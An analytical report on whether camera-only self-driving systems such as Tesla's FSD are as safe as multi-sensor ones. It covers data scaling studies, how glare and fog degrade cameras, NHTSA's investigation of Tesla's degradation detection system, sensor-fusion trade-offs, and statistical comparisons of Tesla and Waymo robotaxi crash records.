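That floor applies to a particular network. A larger image encoder matched the smaller encoder's best result with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. Using three cameras instead of one made no difference to lane keeping but reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4% to 5%.

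Less common manoeuvres improved more slowly than lane keeping, which made up 92% of the data and reached an error of 0.88 metres. Lane changes, at 3% of the data, still had an error of 1.54 metres. Turns, at 5%, had an error of 1.73 metres, and their improvement was beginning to level off.

Closed-loop driving stopped improving much earlier. On two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Making the training images look more like the simulator's did not help, and neither did using a larger planner. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the shortage of recovery examples in imitation learning.

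Li Auto's experience suggests that lidar does not remove this problem. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used seven cameras and a lidar, with up to four million driving examples from about 30,000 hours. Their path error followed

Y = 0.6833 X^(−0.188)

where X is the number of examples, so each doubling cut the error by about 12%. In closed-loop tests in 100 reconstructed scenes, however, safety and comfort improved quickly at first and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

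Other evidence also suggests that failures come from the model's learned behaviour. *Lao Siji* (2026) ran openpilot's camera-based driving model in the AlpaSim simulator, where it could keep its lane and follow another car but could not turn at junctions. Before further training, steering failures outnumbered front collisions by at least 2.5 to 1. Radar might prevent some of the front collisions, but it would not fix the model's inability to turn.

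The gap between the two kinds of test may not be universal. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues that found that the two agreed more closely.

Choosing the data carefully can work better than collecting more of everything. Zheng and colleagues kept their training set at two million examples but doubled the number showing two rare manoeuvres between main and side roads. The path error for those manoeuvres fell by 10% to 17%, about as much as the average error falls when the whole dataset doubles. Quadrupling the number of these examples, which took at most a few thousand more, cut the error by 23% to 33%.

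Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) automated this choice in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They fitted a separate curve to each type of driving data and kept adding the type with the largest predicted benefit. Their method beat other selection methods on NAVSIM's newer score while using up to 80% less data. Selection is not guaranteed to help, though, and *Lao Siji* reports negative results from its own attempts.

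### How many examples a fleet would collect

An event that happens once in ten million miles would occur about three times a day, or 1,100 times a year, in a fleet of one million cars that each drive 30 miles a day. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would contain about 20 examples. NVIDIA's 8,192 hours of driving cover roughly 250,000 miles and would have a 2.5% chance of containing one.

The large fleet's advantage shrinks if its software has to recognise an event before saving it. If the software recognises one in ten, the fleet saves 110 examples a year, and engineers must set some of those aside for testing. A model that handles 100 unseen examples without a failure could still fail in up to 3% of such events, at the 95% confidence level. If the event takes 20 quite different forms, the fleet saves only five or six examples of each per year.

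Distance sensors could reduce the number of training examples a developer needs for some events. A lidar can detect a solid object in the road even if nothing like it appeared in the network's training data. But lidar would only slightly reduce the number of examples needed to train a car to respond to a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

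## What happens when the cameras cannot see clearly?

Glare, fog, dust, darkness and dirt can obscure information that a vision-only model needs, and the car may keep driving normally. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes in which Tesla's FSD software was running in poor visibility. The crashes suggest a serious weakness in how the software warned drivers, but they don't show that radar would have prevented them. Simulator tests suggest that a second type of sensor can make up for a damaged camera, but only if the network has learned when to stop relying on the camera.

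### How an image loses information

A camera pixel collects light during each exposure, up to a limit. When a low sun shines into the lens, many pixels reach that limit, so a pedestrian and the bright sky behind come out the same white. A shorter exposure recovers the bright areas but turns the shaded ones almost black. In *InterFuserDVS*, Sakhai, Sithu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car driving out of a dark tunnel into bright sunshine.

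In darkness the problem is random noise. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N between exposures. With 10,000 photons the noise is 1%, so a coat 5% darker than the wall behind it stands out. With 100 photons the noise is 10%, and a single pixel can't distinguish the coat from the wall. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. With the camera from the earlier distance examples, a pedestrian crossing 10 metres ahead at 1.5 metres per second smears over five pixels during a 1/30-second exposure.

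Fog scatters light out of the line of sight and adds a grey glow of its own. The contrast left at distance d is roughly

C = C₀ e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% remains. If the visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22% of the original contrast. Lidar suffers too, because its light must cross the fog twice, which leaves about 5% of the signal at 50 metres. Radar waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, and pass through almost unaffected.

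Airborne dust acts much like fog but can appear within seconds. Dirt on the lens blocks the same patch of every frame. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* also reports that condensation can form inside Tesla's camera housings and that the car sometimes fails to detect it.

A better network can extract more information from a faint signal and use earlier frames to keep track of a car that was visible a second ago, but it cannot detect a pedestrian if no frame contains any trace of them.

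### Recognising that the view is gone

An image with no visible obstacles may show an empty road or a road hidden by glare. The driving network produces a path in either case, so the car needs some way to tell the two apart. If glare is hiding the road, the car can then slow down or ask the driver to take over.

The timing of that request can determine whether the car crashes. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle that its cameras cannot make out. If the request comes three seconds before the car would reach the vehicle, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops about seven metres short of it. With only one second's notice, even a driver who brakes instantly at the same rate hits the vehicle at about 65 km/h.

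Making the detector more sensitive also produces more false warnings. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and the detector recognises 99% of those minutes but also goes off in 1% of the clear ones. Drivers then get about ten false warnings for every real one and may learn to ignore them. If the car brakes whenever the detector goes off, it will also brake unnecessarily. Raising the detection threshold reduces both problems, but the detector then misses more real impairments.

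### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which FSD was in use and visibility was poor. According to Electrek, the car killed a pedestrian in one of them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

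When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that this system fails. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

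The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This does not mean that the update would have prevented those three, and it would probably not have changed the other six.

On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. That is the number of Teslas equipped with FSD, not the number known to have failed. In its opening summary, NHTSA extends the concern to the updated detection system as well as the original and adds six recent incidents for analysis. It also warns that the count of nine may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search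 for crashes with FSD engaged. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek, and is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

### The July 2026 request

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear on its own. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A bright light may too, if changing the camera's exposure is enough to deal with it.

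NHTSA asks Tesla how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view and then alert the driver, and how far away it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for counts of the detector's correct warnings, false alarms and misses, and for any trade-offs Tesla found when it reduced needless braking. Tesla must also explain why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Finally, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or Elon Musk, including Tesla's claim that supervised FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

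The NHTSA request that drew most attention is for the communications, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had supplied during the first stage. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches things cameras miss. The title suggests that, but it would also suit a paper that examined the claim and rejected it. NHTSA's description is better evidence than the title because the agency has the document, which it calls "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system in the nine crashes.

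Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September. The delayed material includes everything on "Radar Saves Us", the detailed crash data, and any tests Tesla ran in poor visibility before and after it stopped using radar. As of early December 2026, the answers do not appear to be public, and no recall or closure of the case appears to have been announced.

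The public may never see the most useful evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold a presentation on its cameras, saying that publication would help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight reported incidents.

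### Would radar have prevented the crashes?

Judging the cameras from nine crashes requires knowing how many miles the cars drove in glare, fog and dust. Nine crashes over three million such miles would be about one per 330,000 miles, while nine over 300 million would be about one per 33 million. People also crash when the sun is in their eyes, so either rate would need to be compared with that of human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply part of the calculation, but it has not asked for mileage broken down by visibility.

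Radar might have helped in these crashes, because automotive radar detects vehicles ahead better than anything else and is unaffected by glare. However, radar software may filter out a stopped car, and a pedestrian reflects radio waves much more weakly than a car does. The driving software would also have had to act on the radar's reading when the cameras showed nothing. Each car also had a supervising driver who did not prevent the crash, so an earlier warning might have been enough in some cases, without radar.

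The most informative comparison would run the same software with and without radar in the same glare and fog. If Tesla ran tests like this around 2021, they may come close, although its software was changing at the same time.

A handful of crashes is enough to show that the detector can miss ordinary glare or dust until it is too late for a warning to help, but how often this happens is still unknown.

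### Cameras that are harder to blind

Tesla's method for handling glare is "direct photon counting", which it announced on an earnings call in April 2025. According to NHTSA, Tesla said that this eliminates camera degradation from glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw measurements instead of a picture processed for human eyes.

Raw sensor data could help in some cases. Suppose a sensor records brightness from 0 to 4,095, and the processing turns everything above 2,000 white. A pedestrian at 2,600 against a sky at 3,000 would be invisible in the processed image but distinguishable in the raw data. If glare pushes both readings to 4,095, the raw data can't distinguish them either. Raw data also can't make up for a dirty lens, and it helps only a little in thick fog, where little light from the object reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether photon counting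 would have improved detection in each crash, and which cars have it.

An event camera, like the one MIT tested in VISTA 2.0, responds to relative changes in brightness, so it can work over a brightness range of more than a million to one. It is still a camera, so a car that used one would remain vision-only. Sakhai and colleagues added event cameras to InterFuser, a model with ordinary cameras and lidar, and tested it in CARLA. The driving score rose only from 76.2 to 77.2. The new version completed every route, while the original covered 88% of the distance, but the new version lost more marks for infractions.

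One of their simulated cases closely resembles that of the pedestrian behind the van. A car travelling at 30 km/h stopped half a metre short of a pedestrian who had stepped out of a parked truck's shadow. A version with only ordinary cameras needed three more frames to detect the pedestrian. At 20 frames per second, the car would travel another 1.25 metres in that time, enough to cause a collision. This is a single example, though, and the experiment did not measure performance in glare separately.

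### Does a second sensor add risk?

In messages that Electrek published, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that pure vision would be safer than vision with radar. Tesla's engineers had reportedly argued against removing radar.

The argument has some force. The radar may detect a stationary object ahead, perhaps a bridge, while the cameras show a clear road. If the car brakes, it may cause a rear-end collision. If it always relies on the cameras instead, the radar contributes nothing.

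The downside of using both a camera and a radar depends on the rule for combining their detections. Suppose each sensor misses one real obstacle in 1,000, independently of the other. Suppose also that the camera causes one needless braking per 10,000 miles and the radar causes ten.

| The car brakes when | Obstacles missed | Needless braking per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects something | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
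| Either sensor does | 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 11 |
| Both sensors do | 2 in 1,000 | Close to 0 |

With either simple rule, adding the radar improves one column at the expense of the other.

A system that weighs its sensors by their reliability can do better. Suppose the camera's distance estimate is typically off by 3 metres and a poor radar's by 10. A plain average of the two is off by √(3² + 10²) / 2, or 5.2 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. If each estimate instead counts in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, the result is off by

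1 / √(1/3² + 1/10²) = 2.9 metres

So even a poor sensor helps slightly if the system weights it according to its accuracy, but it does harm if the system gives it too much weight. Musk's claim is plausible for a particular radar and way of using it, but it does not hold for sensors in general. Musk conceded this when he wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would beat pure vision, though he maintained that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars are now widely available. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator tests, radar raised one model's score from 43 to 52, which also counts against the general claim, though simulated radar may have fewer false echoes than real radar.

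Disagreement between radar and cameras is also useful. If the radar is tracking a car that has disappeared from the images, the most likely explanation may be that the cameras are blinded, and the software can warn the driver or slow down. A vision-only car has to detect blinding from the images themselves, or from clues such as the time of day and direction of travel, which can be used to predict the sun's position.

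### When both sensors miss

The one-in-a-million figure in the table assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Let each miss an object with probability p, and let a share c of those misses have a common cause that defeats both at once. The chance that both miss is then about

cp + ((1 − c)p)²

With p at one in 1,000:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
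| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of the misses share a cause, the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the two sensors failed independently. It still fails only a tenth as often as one sensor does, so the second sensor is well worth having.

Bad weather can easily make different sensors fail together. Suppose a camera misses half of all objects in the worst 0.2% of driving and none the rest of the time, which averages one miss in 1,000. If a lidar has the same record and the same fog impairs both, they both miss the same object 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the time, or once in 2,000. If glare blinds the camera instead, and the second sensor is a radar that misses one object in 1,000 whatever the light, both miss the same object once in a million. The choice of second sensor therefore matters more than the number of sensors. Two forward cameras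 facing the same low sun, for example, share nearly every cause of failure.

Independent sensors can also feed the same software. If one network combines the camera and radar data and has learned to rely on the camera, the whole system can fail when the camera is blinded, even though the radar is working.

### Damaging one sensor at a time

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of dependence by damaging the camera images, the lidar data or both while models drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The camera faults included whiteout, flare, mud, low light and motion blur. The lidar faults included a blocked sector, missing distant returns and false echoes like those from dust. Each fault lasted the whole route.

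The models used the same type of image and lidar encoders and the same training data. One gave camera and lidar features fixed, equal weight. TransFuser exchanged information between the two sets of features through attention layers. These layers respond to what the features contain but have no separate measure of whether a sensor is working.

Tao and colleagues' own model, VG-SAF, estimates how unreliable each part of the input is. During training, a program damages the images and lidar scans and records where and how badly, and the network learns to predict that record. When driving, the model multiplies the features from each region by e^(−ηV), where V is the estimated unreliability and η is a learned constant, so badly damaged regions fade out. It also shifts weight from one sensor to the other. The table gives driving scores over three runs:

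| Model | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 ± 6.1 | | |
| Lidar only | | 16.8 ± 6.5 | |
| Both, equal weight | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

When the camera was damaged, the equal-weight model did no better than the camera-only model, even though it also had a working lidar. It scored 14.7 against the camera-only model's 18.4, but that difference is within the spread of the runs, so it doesn't show that adding lidar made things worse. TransFuser did benefit from its lidar, and VG-SAF scored about ten points more with the same two sensors.

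Musk's argument requires a slightly different test, comparing driving with a working camera alone to driving with that camera and a faulty second sensor. The experiment included no camera-only model with a working camera and reported no scores for undamaged inputs, so it doesn't show how much each fault worsens performance.

In one simulated low-light drive, TransFuser mistook the gravel beside a bend for road and drove off the carriageway. Its lidar was intact and could have shown where the road went, but its plan still depended mainly on the darkened image. VG-SAF stayed on the road with the same camera input.

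Even VG-SAF relied more on its camera than on its lidar. As damage to the lidar data rose to 90%, the lidar's average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01. With 90% damage to the camera image, the camera's weight fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, still above the lidar's 0.34. The model also barely reacted to shifted colours, perhaps because the shifts were mild. In the University of Tartu's road tests, a more drastic colour error spoiled the driving.

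VG-SAF was trained on the same kinds of fault used in the test, which probably helped it, although the test routes were new and some faults were more severe than in training. Real mud and glare may also look different from the simulated kind. When a sensor failed completely, the model could no longer identify which regions were reliable. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate check on sensor health or a fallback driving policy for such cases.

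## What do the crash records of vision-only fleets show?

Tesla's driverless cars, which rely on cameras, had 24 reported crashes in roughly their first two million miles, through September 2026. Most of the crashes seem to have been minor, and the rate may be falling. But the record is too short to show whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers, and it provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo's multi-sensor cars have a much longer record, and an independent study found that they crash far less often than people do. Tesla's supervised cars have driven billions of miles, but their record reflects both the software and the human supervising it.

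### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California has had a similar rule for test vehicles since 2014. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drove or whether a person was supervising. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so the other companies' crash rates were impossible to calculate.

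Company reports and police records also count different things. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. They fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Until NHTSA amended its order in 2025, a robotaxi company had to report even a scrape to a car's underside as it turned into a car park. The damage thresholds are closer now, but companies still have stronger reasons than private drivers to report every crash that qualifies.

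The choice of sensors can affect how many crashes are reported. IIHS points out that a minor bump is more likely to exceed the damage threshold if it breaks an expensive sensor. A bump that breaks a lidar may therefore be reportable even if the same bump to a camera-only car might not be.

### Robotaxis with a safety monitor

Tesla's Austin service began with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board. By February 2026, eight months later, Tesla had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars had driven an estimated 800,000 miles by then, which would mean about one crash per 57,000 miles.

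The true rate could be quite different, because the number of crashes in any period depends partly on luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the count reasonably well. For 14 crashes, one finds two limits:

- With an expected number of 7.65 crashes, 14 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time.
- With an expected number of 23.5 crashes, 14 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

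Dividing 800,000 miles by these two numbers gives a true rate between one crash per 105,000 miles and one per 34,000. This range accounts only for chance, not for errors in the mileage. If the cars had actually driven 600,000 miles, both distances would be a quarter shorter.

The count for cars with monitors has since reached 19, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). Motorhead, a blogger who is highly critical of Tesla, bases the count on NHTSA's data. Two of the crashes caused injuries, and one injured person went to hospital.

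Tesla hid its descriptions of these crashes from the public until the middle of 2026, when it released 17 of them. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* concludes that the software was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes, and that in many of them inattentive drivers hit the Tesla from behind or from the side. Fault doesn't settle the matter completely, since a car that brakes for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind, but Waymo's reports show much the same pattern.

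Nobody outside Tesla can say how many crashes the monitors prevented or calculate a reliable crash rate for the whole period. In July 2026 Tesla said that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. That figure probably includes trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists as a robotaxi market although the cars there run supervised FSD with a safety driver. Any crashes on those trips probably appear in NHTSA's separate records for driver-assistance systems.

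### Driverless robotaxis

Tesla began running cars without monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that six months later, Tesla's head of AI software said they had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Dividing that distance by three, as in the earlier calculation for rare failures, rules out only rates above one incident per 127,000 miles at 95% confidence. A fleet averaging one notable incident every 150,000 miles could still have produced the same record.

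A larger problem is that Tesla doesn't define "notable." Motorhead finds three driverless crashes a month in NHTSA's data from May to July, so Tesla's cars had already crashed at least six times when the company made the claim. Tesla may reasonably consider a scrape at walking pace not notable, but without a definition nobody can compare its figure of zero with another company's.

The mileage has grown quickly since then. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reports one million miles as of early September. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about two million miles) as of the end of that month.

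| Date in 2026 | Driverless miles so far | Driverless crashes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 | 9 |
| Start of September | 1 million | 18 |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million | 24 |

The 24 driverless crashes in two million miles amount to one per 83,000 miles, with a 95% interval from one per 56,000 to one per 130,000. Eighteen came in roughly the first million miles and six in the second. If the rate had stayed constant, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen only about 2% of the time. The improvement is probably real, though the dates for miles and crashes don't line up exactly and late reports could still add to September's count. Motorhead describes a surge in August and September and argues that crashes have grown faster than miles, but the driverless figures don't support that.

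On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make clear whether this total includes supervised driving or testing. The miles could all be driverless, because the driverless total doubled in September and at that pace would have reached about ten million by December. Even if they are, dividing ten million by 24 crashes would give a badly misleading rate, because the crash count stops two months earlier.

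The cars operate in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, often only in outlying areas. For most of this period there were very few of them. Electrek found 14 driverless cars active in one week in mid-2026, but by October NHTSA estimated the robotaxi fleet at 1,000 vehicles.

### How serious the driverless crashes were

By Motorhead's count, only one of the 24 driverless crashes involved an injury, and it also led to a hospital visit. This seems to be a September crash in Dallas. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reports that a car with two riders drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph, and that one rider later claimed to have sought medical care. NHTSA's form lists this as a minor injury with hospitalisation, which sounds much worse than the event described. The crash is still a perception failure of a kind,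 since a careful driver might have seen the pothole and slowed down.

The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, has carried passengers in Austin since 3 September. It was involved in eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened during driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h, while the two with injuries happened at higher speeds with test drivers. A car at 8 km/h has about a fortieth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. The four driverless crashes may already be among the 24 above, so adding them could count them twice. Tesla has not published the Cybercab's mileage separately, so its crash rate cannot be compared with the Model Y's.

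Remote driving also makes the crash record harder to interpret. Motorhead found five crashes, three of them since January, in which a Tesla employee was driving the robotaxi remotely. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla told NHTSA that its automated system was engaged in all five crashes. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, contain no such case.

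Remote drivers' mistakes caused these five crashes, so in one sense the crashes make the network's record look worse than it is. But whenever a person has to take over, the network has failed at a task that a fully driverless system must handle. Crash reports leave out the times when the remote driver succeeded, and a count of those would better measure how independent the cars are.

### Miles needed to learn about deaths

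None of this driving is enough to estimate a death rate. The United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and the rate has fallen slightly since. To show at 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than 1.2, its cars would have to drive these distances:

| Deaths in that distance | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| None | 250 million |
| One | 395 million |
| Two | 525 million |
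| Five | 876 million |

Tesla's driverless cars had covered less than 1% of the shortest of these distances by the end of September. Using a national rate of 1.1 would raise the distance in the first row to about 270 million miles.

A safe fleet could easily fail the test in the first row. If its true death rate were half the national one, it would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 250 million miles, and would then need to drive more miles to pass. The national rate is also a lenient standard for a robotaxi, since it includes old cars, drunk drivers and fast rural roads. A stricter standard, such as the rate for sober drivers in new cars on the same streets, would require even more miles.

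Analysts therefore study more common events, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, where speed largely determines both. The assumption is weaker for a vision-only car if the main worry is a rare failure to see something at high speed.

### Waymo's record

The IIHS researchers tried to count only the robotaxi crashes that would have been reported to the police. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. Then they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a person who complained of pain and left did not. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles.

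The crash rate was one per 780,000 miles, 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places over the same years. Injury crashes were 81% less common and single-vehicle crashes 85% less common. Waymo's own researchers reached similar conclusions in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. The two studies cover much of the same driving, so their agreement supports the methods more than it adds new evidence.

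The weakest step is judging which crashes a reasonable person would report, because a stricter or looser standard would change Waymo's count but not the human one. Still, that judgement would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 250,000 miles, and at that rate Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes instead of 64.

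The same method gives a rough estimate for Tesla's driverless cars. If 22% of their 24 crashes were serious enough for a police report, that would be about five crashes.

| | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, every reported crash | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000–130,000 |
| Tesla, if 22% would reach the police | About 5 | 400,000 | 170,000–1.2 million |
| Waymo, crashes that would reach the police | 64 | 780,000 | 610,000–1.0 million |
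| Human drivers in Waymo's cities | | 250,000 | |

The first and last rows count different things, so the threefold gap between them doesn't show that Tesla is three times as dangerous as a human driver. On the second row Tesla looks safer than people, though the interval also includes rates that are clearly worse. The 22% is a guess and may be too low, because NHTSA's 2025 amendment removed many trivial incidents from the reports. If a third of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to count, its rate would match the human rate. Anyone with the full crash descriptions could apply the IIHS rules to all 24 crashes and replace this guess with a count.

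### Why the two fleets cannot settle the sensor question

Even a perfect count of crashes would not show whether Waymo's lidar and radar explain a difference between the companies. Waymo's own results vary greatly between cities. Its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. Relative to local drivers, Waymo's cars crashed 2.7 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its rate was 4% above the human rate. Waymo's cars use much the same sensors in these cities, so sensors cannot explain the gaps between them, and a gap of that size between Tesla and Waymo need not come from sensors either.

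The fleets also differ in how much they drive. In mid-2026 Electrek counted about 697 crash reports from Waymo and 18 from Tesla, and rightly rejected the conclusion that Tesla was safer. Waymo had roughly 3,000 robotaxis and was completing more than 500,000 paid trips a week. In late October Elon Musk celebrated a week in which Tesla's robotaxis drove further than Waymo's in Austin. Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as far nationally.

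Waymo has also had years to find and fix common faults, since it opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, while Tesla's driverless service is less than a year old. Comparing each company's first two million driverless miles might be fairer, but the reporting rules and the state of AI were different when Waymo drove its first two million. The companies also differ in their driving networks, maps, safety checks and use of remote staff, and with only two fleets, no statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of the sensors.

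No third vision-only fleet appears to publish comparable crash figures. Many private cars run comma.ai's openpilot, but drivers supervise the system, and comma.ai does not seem to release crash rates for these cars.

### Supervised driving

Tesla has far more data on supervised cars. It had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 苏. Nine EU countries now allow the software, and more than 100,000 users in Europe have driven over 160 million kilometres with it.

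Crashes are also rising. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes, four of them fatal, with Tesla's driver assistance in use in July 2026, the most in any month. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments between January and September, 414 of them off the motorway. Motorhead's growth rates imply that these crashes rose by about 170%, from about 350 in the same months of 2025.

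That is much faster than the growth in subscriptions. A shift towards city driving, which is harder, can explain very little of the difference. The share of FSD miles driven off the motorway rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. Even if a city mile were three times as dangerous as a motorway mile, this would raise the average crash rate by only 7%. Either each subscriber now uses the software much more, which is plausible as it improves, or crashes per mile have gone up. Motorhead says that Tesla's own safety reports also show a decline in miles per collision.

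The deaths are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose 1.5 million Teslas each drove 500 miles in July with driver assistance on. At the national death rate, those 750 million miles would bring about nine deaths, so four fatal crashes would be a good result. If each car drove only 200 miles, the same rate would bring between three and four deaths. NHTSA's count also includes crashes on Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, so dividing the count by FSD miles alone gives the wrong rate.

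Much of the detail in the crash records remains secret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in NHTSA's filings and criticised how little the redacted records reveal. Lambert says the public had never connected July's four fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD. Without descriptions of the crashes, an outsider can't tell whether the Tesla hit someone or a drunk driver hit the Tesla.

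### Is supervised FSD nine times safer than a person?

Tesla says that cars using FSD have about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In June it claimed ten times fewer, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). A person supervises all of these cars, so the figure does not measure how the software would perform by itself.

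The comparison with the average driver may not show how much the software helps. Drivers choose when to use it, and many probably switch it off when the road looks difficult. If people have one major crash per million miles on easy roads and five per million on hard ones, and drive a fifth of their miles on hard roads, they average 1.8 per million. A system used only on easy roads would then look 1.8 times as safe as the average driver even if it made no difference. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, with better brakes and automatic emergency braking, and their owners may be safer drivers.

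Effects like these multiply, so they could explain much of a ninefold gap, though perhaps not all of it. A fairer comparison would use the same Tesla owners on the same types of road, with FSD on and off. It would also have to count crashes just after the driver takes over, since these often result from software failures.

### The "25x" claim for FSD v15

On 21 November 2026 Tesla began giving some customers version 15 of FSD. Tesla says a new vision encoder has cut the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25, but it does not give the baseline, as Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports Electrek's estimate that the new rate would be about one critical intervention per 50,000 miles, which implies about one per 2,000 miles before.

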